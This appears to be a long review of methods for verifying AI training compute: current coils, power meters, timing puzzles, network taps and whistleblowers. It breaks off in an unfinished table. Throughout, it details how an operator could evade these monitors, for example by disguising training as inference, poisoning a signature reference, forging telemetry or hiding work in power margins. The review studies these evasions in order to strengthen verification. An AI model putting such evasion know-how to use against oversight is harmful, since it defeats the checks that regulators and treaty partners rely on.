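Hardware security helps most clearly against companies. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid reporting rules to attack mainly through software, for example by exploiting weak secure boot or restructuring its workloads. Signed firmware and attestation already make forgery much harder for such a company, because it would have to find a flaw in the chip's security instead of just changing a driver. A regulator could require these features on existing H100s, but the regulator would still need to deal with disguised work and account for the rest of each chip's time.

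Ansari's middle category contains well-funded non-state groups operating where the authorities leave them alone. They could attack some chips physically, for example by measuring a circuit's power use to learn its secret key. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of every chip's identity and location, so that an attacker can use a stolen key to impersonate only one chip. If the verifier accepted a report from any genuine chip, a single stolen key might be enough to deceive it.

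A state can afford specialized laboratories, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that a state has its own manufacturer add a back door to an entire production run. Attestation gives a foreign verifier very little protection against this. An open FlexHEG device that both sides had inspected could give much better protection, provided that tampering left marks and inspectors could visit, but no such device is available to buy.

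Adding a device would probably be far cheaper than replacing the chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. At 5 percent of the chip price, equipping 4 million H100s would cost $6 billion, compared with $120 billion for new ones. But these percentages are guesses about what buyers would tolerate, and a secure device could cost more.

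The delay may matter more than the price. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Even if operators replaced or upgraded 99 percent of those 4 million chips, the remaining 40,000 would be enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

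## Can a verifier measure the work without relying on the operator's software?

Since better-protected chips are years away, a verifier might measure existing chips from outside with its own equipment. It could record the current a chip draws, time the chip's answers to puzzles, or copy the data entering and leaving a group of servers. An operator could no longer forge the readings just by changing a driver, but it could still disguise the work.

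### Measuring a chip's current

A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire that fits around a cable and senses the changing magnetic field of the current inside. Fitting one doesn't require cutting the cable or installing software. Gargiulo and Kulp put one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second, compared with one a second in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study.

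Gargiulo and Kulp's collection includes 930 undisguised five-second traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference, and 250 of idle time or non-AI work such as sorting. The AI traces come from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. A two-stage random forest, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, classified each trace using 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength varies with frequency. It correctly labeled 97 percent of traces when tested on models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

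The very high sampling rate was unnecessary. Nearly all the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second. A slower, cheaper recorder would probably be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. As in the telemetry study, they tested each disguise on a classifier that was given examples of only the other three. The detection ranges below are 95 percent intervals across the 17 models, and the speed losses come from four of them.

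| Disguise | Caught with no examples of disguise | Caught with examples of the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

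LoRA was also the hardest disguise to detect from telemetry. Its optimizer update fills only about 1 percent of the trace, which is too little to change statistics calculated over all five seconds. The added rule looks for the update itself, which shows up as a short dip in the current:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

Ordinary forward and backward passes give a value near zero, while the disguised LoRA traces had a median of about 0.68. If the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies, the rule relabels the trace as training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that no undisguised inference or non-AI trace in their collection would trigger the rule. It still added some false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set the depth. They designed the rule for a disguise they already knew about, so its 98 percent detection rate is weak evidence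 of how well it would catch a new one.

The disguises may slow training less on larger models. Splitting up the update reduced training speed by 56 percent on a model with 4 billion weights, but by only 28 percent on one with about 20 billion. For LoRA mixed with inference, the slowdown fell from 69 to 34 percent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest was also the only mixture-of-experts model. But frontier models are far larger than any of these, so a verifier shouldn't count on slowdowns at the upper end of this range.

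The recordings also leave out some of what a verifier would encounter in a real data center. The inference traces cover only models processing prompts, not generating text. Every training trace contains at least one complete training step, but a five-second recording of a frontier run might not. Scher and Thiergart put one step of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, at about 6.2 seconds. Longer recordings would easily solve this second problem.

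### Recording only the permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier learned from labeled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart call this the default approach and doubt it would work against a state. The verifier would have to build the classifier on its own chips and then apply it to chips, software and models that may be quite different. A state could also accept slower training to make it resemble inference. For example, if training normally uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent, matching the lower figure would only double the length of the run.

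One proposal is to record a "signature" of the permitted work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running, say, an approved chatbot, and measure the chips' activity while it ran. The verifier would check only that later measurements stayed close to the recorded ones. A cheater would have to imitate one specific workload on one specific cluster, which is harder than just not looking like training.

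The signature approach would also protect some secrets. A model should produce much the same signal whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record the signal while the model works on harmless data. The inspectors would still see the code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site with restricted contact with their home country. They would also have to return whenever the operator introduced a new type of workload. Scher and Thiergart still rate the approach as highly feasible within two years.

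Kimpson tested this idea in November 2026, using a similar coil on one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. He recorded 23.4 hours of idle time, inference, undisguised training and five kinds of disguised training. The signature check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one five-second window from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits and get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work, meaning idling, reading prompts and generating text. He then set a threshold that 5 percent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded.

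The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. That day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught but left them out of the delay.)

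The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but 28.5 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how often false alarms on a busy chatbot server would lead to an inspection.

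The disguises were also easier than they could have been. Kimpson didn't adapt them to the detector or include LoRA training mixed with inference. One run, in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses, came very close to the threshold. The 99.9 percent figure therefore doesn't show that signatures work better than Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier against the hardest disguise.

### Loud and silent failures

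A signature check depends on its reference, which is a set of recordings of permitted work. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can ruin the check. In a loud failure, the monitor keeps raising alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so it appears to work perfectly.

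One part of the reference trains the forest on permitted work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. The kind of failure depends on which part is wrong.

| Problem with the reference | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time is missing from both parts | An alarm is nearly always on already | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle time is missing only from the forest's examples | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
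| Training makes up 5% of the part that sets the threshold | Misses the best-hidden run entirely | Flags less than before | Silent |
| Training makes up 7% of the forest's examples | Misses a full fine-tuning run entirely | Flags no more than before | Silent |

In the second row, the forest has no examples of idle time, so it gives idle time high anomaly scores. Those scores raise the threshold enough that training workloads also pass. This could easily happen by accident.

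The last two rows show results that an operator might try to cause by training while the inspectors record. In the third row, 18 windows of training (about 90 seconds of recording) among 340 of permitted work were enough to cause this. The verifier therefore has to watch the chips closely during the recording, which is why temporary access to the code matters so much.

A verifier can reveal some silent failures with a control test, in which it runs a workload it knows to be training and checks that the monitor flags it. The monitor flagged every window of such a test when it had a good reference, but only 0.17 percent of windows with the reference in the second row, so a single test would have exposed the problem.

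The same test would not have exposed the problem in the third row, where the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run entirely. Kimpson concludes that a control test has to resemble the permitted work as closely as the hidden training it represents does. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training, though only to test the monitor.

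Signatures were fairly stable when the reference covered several days. Over five days, the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation, each the first window of its run. But when Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one run, the check flagged 29 percent of the text generation recorded on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to visit several times before they could leave the monitor running by itself.

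### Signatures compared with classifiers

Kimpson also trained a conventional classifier on recordings from the same chip. The classifier also caught all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes of text generation. So the main advantage of signatures in this experiment was that they didn't need examples of forbidden work.

Classifiers that learned from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did worse on Kimpson's. The version whose data included examples of disguise labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The version without those examples made this mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows, but missed the best-hidden run completely. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two studies used different models and different settings on their recording equipment. Still, the results support Scher and Thiergart's concern about applying a classifier to systems it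 has no examples of.

An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time the chip was doing harmless non-AI work. The check also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never changed a model.

Signatures would therefore suit an agreement under which the operator must declare everything it runs and explain any departure. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself mean anyone has cheated. Signatures would be a poor fit for a public cloud, where thousands of customers start new programs every day. A classifier is a better choice there because it at least estimates whether the work is training.

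### From one chip to a building

The 90-day training run in the earlier example uses 32,200 chips, and few operators would let a verifier put a coil on each one. Kimpson and colleagues expect that meters will usually measure a whole rack or building and take about ten readings a second. They simulate such a meter and search its readings for the rhythm of chips computing and communicating together, using a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch drifts.

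In the simulations, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, using only two readings a second. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the meter caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of permitted runs. This disguise changes how much work the chips do in each step, which makes learning less efficient. In small experiments, disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

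These are encouraging figures for a simulation, though other work with a similar cycle would also set off the meter.

A power meter is much less useful for compute accounting. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The verifier can measure only the total energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format and the values being multiplied, and the operator controls both. The paper calculates β, the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power record, as a share of the machine's capacity for declared work.

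Measurements on NVIDIA A100s gave a β of 1.16 in the worst case. β can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. An A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if declared 16-bit work takes half the chip's time, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. The worst case assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but hidden work in an actual test still amounted to 0.41 of capacity. When the verifier could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, β fell to 0.059.

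Suppose these ratios held for a data center with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier worked example. An operator hiding 0.41 of the chips' peak capacity could complete 10^26 operations in about 28 days. At 0.059, it would need about 196 days. Even in the best case, the operator of a large data center could still complete a slow secret run.

### Timing a chip's answers to puzzles

A busy chip usually takes longer to solve a puzzle than an idle one. Monfared and colleagues use this delay to look for hidden activity without relying on the chip's own counters. A verifier sends a puzzle containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took.

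They consider four settings, which differ in what the verifier can trust:

1. The verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU.
2. The server's main processor has a trusted execution environment, but the GPU has no protection.
3. The processor and the GPU both use the vendor's confidential computing.
4. The verifier trusts the server but not the GPU, for example because the server resists tampering.

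The paper concentrates on the first setting, which is also the one that matters most with a determined operator. It tests four kinds of puzzle, or probe:

| Probe | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one has a small enough hash | Other work using the cores and memory | Constant power use |
| Verifiable delay function | Carry out a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the last | Other work on the general-purpose cores | Constant computing |
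| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices | Other work on the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | High power use |
| Memory residency | Hash random data stored in the GPU's memory | Moving the data out to make room for something else | A large block of memory |

Proof of work depends on luck. The GPU looks for an input x for which:

H(x) < target

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average. The target in the experiments was one success in about 17 million attempts. Even an idle GPU will sometimes need far more than that, so the verifier has to average many answers to tell whether a delay is due to other work or chance. The delay function takes a much more predictable amount of time.

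Monfared and colleagues ran language models alongside the puzzles on two NVIDIA chips, the older T4 and the H100. On the T4, a model with about 1 billion weights slowed the proof of work somewhat, and one with 7 billion slowed it more. Larger models also caused longer delays in matrix multiplication on the H100.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and sent challenges at random times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion weights did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data, so some of the data had to be moved out, which caused a detectable delay.

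The other three probes use more power and slow down the operator's legitimate work, because they constantly compete with it. The memory test barely affects power use or legitimate work, but the operator can't use the 60 gigabytes for anything else. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so the test would suit chips the operator declares idle much better than chips serving customers.

Monfared and colleagues call all these measurements "heuristic indicators" rather than proofs. They leave the delay threshold for triggering an alarm to later work, so they report no false-positive or detection rate. Unlike the studies of electric current, theirs didn't compare training with inference.

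A slow answer to a puzzle suggests that the chip is busy, but it doesn't show what the chip is running, because a popular chatbot would keep it busy too. The puzzles are therefore most useful for checking a claim that chips are idle or running only a small model.

A fast answer isn't conclusive either, because it may have come from another chip. To make this substitution harder, the researchers use small rounding differences that reveal which model of GPU did the calculation, but these can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the probes run on the operator's untrusted hardware, whereas a coil or power meter belongs to the verifier.

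### Copying the traffic and repeating the work

Measurements of current, power and time can at best indicate what type of work a chip is doing. A verifier has to repeat the work to find out exactly what the chip computed. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in 2026, tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side therefore uses its own machines and checks the other's results. The data would take the following path:

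1. A group of AI servers can communicate with the outside world only through a monitored fiber link.
2. A network tap on that link copies the passing traffic and calculates hashes of it. The tap is a simple device that runs no software.
3. The operator and the verifier both receive the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and checks that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
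5. The operator feeds those data into a set of isolated computers inside its own data center. The operator, the verifier and a third party have each supplied some of these computers.
6. Each party's computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared calculation and decide whether the rules allowed it.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they don't, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

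Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a fiber splitter, which is essentially two strands of glass fused together so that the same light reaches both parties. Inspectors can examine the splitter under a microscope. The complicated computers don't need everyone's trust, because one party's machines can't release a result that the others dispute.

Because the verifier chooses from all the recorded traffic, this design could also expose undeclared jobs, which re-running declared work alone can't do. If an undeclared job sends data through the link, the operator will have no declared job that produces the same data.

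Cankaya suggests dividing inference chips into groups of a few hundred. Like the groups under a bandwidth cap, these would be too small for a large secret training run. At the speeds in the earlier worked example, 300 chips would need about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations, unless they exchanged updates with other groups through the taps. Permitted training is harder to monitor, because the verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or tap the very fast links between its servers.

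An operator might try to get data out without using the monitored link, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya doesn't think a verifier can block such channels completely, but hopes to keep them below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take about 35 years. But with Scher and Thiergart's cautious estimate of 17 bits per token, the same channel could carry about 59 tokens of text per second, enough for a conversation with a secret chatbot. The design is therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at preventing people outside from using it.

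Cankaya's goal is for the whole system, which nobody has built yet, to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device for one important component would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly inexpensive parts.

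Some of the technology is already in commercial use. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, where Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to copy and timestamp network traffic. But the exchange isn't trying to defeat its own monitoring equipment, and an operator under a treaty might be. A treaty would also need a filter to remove secret messages from the timing and headers of network packets. The most advanced filter Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has yet built the simpler, fixed-circuit version he thinks a treaty would need.

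Researchers also don't know how much of the traffic at an AI data center comes from things other than AI jobs, such as remote logins and file transfers, or whether an operator could account for all of it. They haven't worked out how to install and power the taps securely, and they don't know how often honest mistakes would look like cheating. A mismatch could come from a lie, a software bug or a single bit that flipped by accident, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate it.

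### Access, protection and larger tests

None of these methods would work from a distance against a determined operator. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their coil to require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Cankaya assumes that guards or cameras record everyone who enters the data center and every device they touch, and that sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals. A verifier can send timed puzzles over a network, but still has to know which chip is answering. Cankaya's version of the memory test would put a timing device close to the server, because reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that such a device can tell the two apart in practice.

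The measuring equipment needs protection too. Someone could move a coil, connect a second power cable or run a fiber around a tap. Even without tampering, Kimpson's coil missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. Still, a coil or a tap is much easier to protect than an AI chip, because it does one simple job and the verifier can build, seal and replace it.

The experiments so far are much smaller than the systems a verifier would have to monitor. The two studies of electrical current each used a single H200 hosted by Amodo Design. Monfared and colleagues tested individual chips, and the study of building-level power used simulated data. A more convincing test would measure many chips training one model together, next to servers handling weeks of real customer traffic. The people hiding the training should also be able to study the detector and adapt to it,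 because an operator with its own data center and a spare coil could do the same.

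## What is software monitoring still worth?

Software monitoring can be very useful or almost useless, depending on what the monitored party can tamper with and what it is willing to risk.

| Party | Can it disguise its work? | Can it forge the readings? | What software adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant of an honest provider | Yes | Not readings the provider collects beneath the tenant's software | The main check on what the chips are doing |
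| Company that wants to prove compliance | Yes, but it has no reason to | Yes, but it has no reason to | Cheap records that others can test |
| Careless or low-skilled violator | Probably not well | Probably not well | Detection at close to the published rates |
| Firm willing to cheat | Yes | Yes, at some legal risk | More records to falsify and more people to involve |
| State | Yes | Yes | Very little without independent checks |

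Software monitoring is most useful against a cloud tenant. Detection rates measured on disguised work apply directly to that case, and a provider that can classify the jobs it runs can catch compute structuring more easily. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification only as a supplement to stronger methods, since it can't show which model a customer trained or on what data. But they think a narrow rule against certain kinds of AI development might need less verification. Cloud providers could use classification to separate development from other work, and the verifier would then examine only the development closely.

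A careless violator might be a company that misjudges the size of a training run, or a team that starts one without telling its lawyers. It controls its own machines but doesn't try to hide anything, so a classifier should catch nearly all such runs. Nobody knows what share of violations would be careless.

A company can't prove its compliance with telemetry alone, because its honest records look just like a skilled forger's. To support its claim, it can keep dated records from the start, which costs very little. It can also let a verifier repeat randomly chosen jobs and compare its telemetry with readings from an electricity meter.

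A firm willing to cheat could technically forge its telemetry, but doing so would weaken its legal position. The firm might pass off an unreported run as an oversight, but it would have trouble explaining a program that fabricates telemetry. A court can also order the firm to hand over its documents and order its staff to testify.

A state doesn't face that danger from a rival's courts. Scher and Thiergart assume such an adversary when they doubt that a verifier could classify workloads from power readings, and they leave less capable adversaries to future work. Their doubts therefore don't necessarily apply to companies. A state that means to keep an agreement could also use software to monitor its own companies, though a rival would have little reason to trust the results.

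### The cost of evasion in chip time

One claimed benefit of monitoring is that it makes cheating expensive. If a disguise removes a share L of the training speed, the same run needs this much chip time:

chip time = original chip time ÷ (1 − L)

Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of 28.1 to 69.3 percent. The table applies those losses to the 90-day run of 10^26 operations, at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed.

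| Loss of training speed | Chip time | Chips for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 32,200 | $350 million |
| 28.1% | 1.4 times | 44,800 | $490 million |
| 33.8% | 1.5 times | 48,600 | $530 million |
| 69.3% | 3.3 times | 104,900 | $1.1 billion |

The classifier caught the disguise with the lowest overhead every time, so that figure is a poor guide to the overhead of successful evasion. The disguise that often escaped detection, LoRA mixed with inference, had an overhead of between 33.8 and 69.3 percent. But LoRA can't replace a full frontier training run, and nobody has measured the overhead of successfully hiding one.

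That burden could also be lower than the table suggests. In their study of building-level power, Kimpson and colleagues found only one class of disguise that didn't slow the workload, and they point out that Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test it. That class still required 1.9 to 3.7 times the normal amount of computation.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising a workload gets harder with each level a verifier monitors, from the chip to the cluster to the building, since the disguise has to work at all of them. This is plausible, but nobody has tested one disguise against all three at once. An operator who forges telemetry also doesn't need to disguise the workload from a classifier that reads it, but would still have to deceive any meter outside the operator's control.

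### Checking the readings against the electricity meter

False records also have to agree with records that the operator can't change. Rahman and Tajdari's desktop test gives some idea of how this could work. They ran 49 workloads on a computer with a consumer GPU and compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's reading of the whole machine. For undisguised work, the relationship was about:

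wall power = 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

The typical error was 38 watts. Ordinary AI and scientific jobs drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. Jobs using four families of disguise drew 180 to 230 watts more, because they kept the computer's main processor busy. The GPU's readings don't cover that processor, so the extra load appeared only in power measured at the wall outlet.

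None of these readings was false, so the experiment tested disguise, not forgery. Its results still suggest which forgeries a power meter would expose. If a GPU drew 650 watts and its forged telemetry reported 300, the 350-watt gap would be about nine times the typical error. If the operator instead replayed telemetry from a busy chatbot server that also drew 650 watts, the meter reading would match the forged telemetry.

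Small amounts of hidden work are harder to find in a large building. If 10,000 chips draw 650 watts each, they use 6.5 megawatts, and 1 percent of that, 65 kilowatts, is enough to run 100 chips. A verifier who can't predict the building's other power use to within 65 kilowatts could miss them. Kimpson and colleagues note that the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states, so the verifier can know this other power use only within a range. The verifier has to allow for the highest value in that range, which leaves the operator room to hide work.

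The meter also has to cover every source of power. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the meter's readings with the building's cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. A forger has to keep each extra record consistent with the rest, but only records outside the forger's control add much.

### People who might talk

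Forgery may also need accomplices, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developers' lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data-center technicians and suppliers' staff.

An employee may help with a forbidden run without knowing that the company hasn't declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to be able to compare the company's declarations with what they know. The company would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, because the company might be watching their homes and computers. There, each employee would use a supervised computer to privately read the declarations about their own work. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out.

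Money could encourage people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its awards are 10 to 30 percent of the fines a tip helps bring about, which implies fines of at least $2 billion. An AI scheme could also offer asylum to people who report on their own government.

In an interview, an employee may reveal a violation by accident, and people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another on its details. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on which questions are allowed. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

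Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective", but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these methods unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Neither paper gives a measured detection rate for AI violations, so the more cautious judgment seems right.

If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be about a 95 percent chance of at least one report if 300 people knew, but only about 10 percent if ten did. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the loyalties of people in a small, carefully chosen team are unlikely to be independent. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink the team further.

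This layer may also be weaker against forged telemetry than against attacks on hardware. An academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough that a verifier might be able to contact most of the leading ones. Many more people have the skills to change what a driver reports. But even if only a few engineers knew about the forgery, the researchers training the hidden model would still know about the run.

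### What is available now

The counters that Rahman and Tajdari use exist on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 and need no special configuration, so a regulator could start collecting their readings almost immediately.

Hardware alternatives will take much longer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify agreed rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that hardware for enforcing rules still exists largely as policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant paths needed for trustworthy telemetry "do not yet exist".

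Before that hardware arrives, a verifier could use software monitoring to learn what normal work looks like in a real data center, how often the software breaks down, and how many false alarms it produces. The verifier could also keep the records and examine them again with a better classifier, though this would not correct any forged records.

For an international agreement, inspectors may be more realistic than software for now. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centers can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count chips and install meters this year if the state agrees to let them in.

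### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 100 of a data center's 10,000 chips are secretly training, and a classifier judges one 30-second window from each chip. At Rahman and Tajdari's overall rates, it catches 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the others:

real alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Only about one alarm in four is real. The proportion depends heavily on how many chips are training:

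| Chips training secretly | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

This extrapolation is rough because the false-positive rate could be quite different on busy chatbot servers, and a new disguise could sharply reduce the detection rate.

A persistence rule, which requires several flagged windows before an alarm, could greatly reduce false alarms. If the verifier waits for three flagged windows in a row, and errors are independent from one window to the next, about 97 of the training chips still raise an alarm, while the expected number of false alarms falls from 303 to 0.3. But if the false alarms come from one kind of permitted job that always resembles training, the same 303 chips will trigger the rule every time. The actual number is probably between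 these two extremes, and it can be estimated only from long recordings of real work.

The verifier could also look at the total number of flags. An honest data center would produce about 306 per window, with a typical random variation of 17, while the one with 100 training chips would produce about 402. Random variation is very unlikely to explain that difference, but an honest data center would produce the same count if its false-positive rate rose from 3.06 to 4.02 percent. A change in customers' requests might be enough to cause that rise.

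Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the probability that a workload is training, so its users can choose how readily it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which doesn't want to accuse its customers.

A second example comes from Kimpson's monitor, which raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce:

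10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms per day

This estimate is even rougher because it extrapolates from a single false alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. Kimpson's 95 percent upper bound for idle time is 0.6 false alarms per chip per hour, or 144,000 a day across 10,000 chips. For text generation, the upper bound of 6.3 an hour would mean about 1.5 million a day, but the test is also consistent with no false alarms.

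The 27,000 figure already includes a persistence rule, because the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five windows were suspicious. Kimpson also tried rules from two out of three to five out of five. All of them caught every hidden training episode, but there were too few false alarms to show which rule was best.

A verifier could instead wait for alarms on several chips, since a large training run needs many chips. Suppose it responds only when at least three chips in the same eight-chip server raise an alarm within the same minute. If false alarms on different chips were independent, the 27,000 false alarms a day would fall to about 0.7 false responses a day. But a software update that reached all eight chips together could still trigger a response.

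Kimpson and colleagues tested a more careful way to pool evidence in their simulations of a building's power meter. For each five-minute window, they calculated p, roughly the share of permitted windows that looked at least as suspicious. They converted it into a factor:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window with p = 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.7, and one with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5. The monitor multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the windows are independent, permitted work has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an alarm, however long the verifier watches.

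Against the best disguise, this method flagged 44 percent of training runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Pooling makes the number of alarms more manageable, but in 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence didn't grow on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

### Is a mismatch a fault or a violation?

Kimpson notes that even when an alarm is correct, the operator may have departed from its declared work by mistake or for a legitimate reason. Equipment can also mislead a verifier. On one NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the chip's power management caused a slow rhythm whenever the load varied. A data center may also use batteries to smooth its demand and help the electricity grid, which could hide the rhythm of training.

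A verifier that treats every mismatch as cheating will accuse honest operators and may destroy the agreement, but accepting every technical excuse would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. Suppose the monitoring software is offline 1 percent of the time on average, and the verifier considers this normal. An operator with 10,000 chips could arrange the outages to keep 100 chips unmonitored at any moment. As with unattested work, those 100 chips would matter under a threshold of 10^24 operations but hardly under one of 10^26.

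Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each building's known harmless rhythms, as astronomers do for instruments that detect gravitational waves. This would reduce false alarms, but an operator who knew the list could adjust the rhythm of a training run to match one on it.

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier respond to ambiguous findings in steps. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by checking more chips or interviewing more staff. If the operator cooperates, the verifier could next use methods that reveal more than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter an operator from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one.

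These steps work only if there are few cases to investigate. A consultative commission of experts from both sides could settle several disputes a week, but not 27,000 a day. The two sides would therefore need to measure the ordinary rate of faults before attaching penalties to an alarm.

### When a quiet monitor misleads

False confidence may do more harm than false alarms, because nobody investigates when a monitor is quiet. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an operator is cheating. Its monitor catches 95 percent of disguised training and raises a false alarm on 3 percent of honest operators. If the monitor stays quiet, the chance of cheating becomes:

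P(cheating | quiet) = 0.1 × P(quiet | cheating) ÷ [0.1 × P(quiet | cheating) + 0.9 × 0.97]

| How a cheater would behave | Chance that the monitor stays quiet | Chance of cheating after a quiet result |
|---|---|---|
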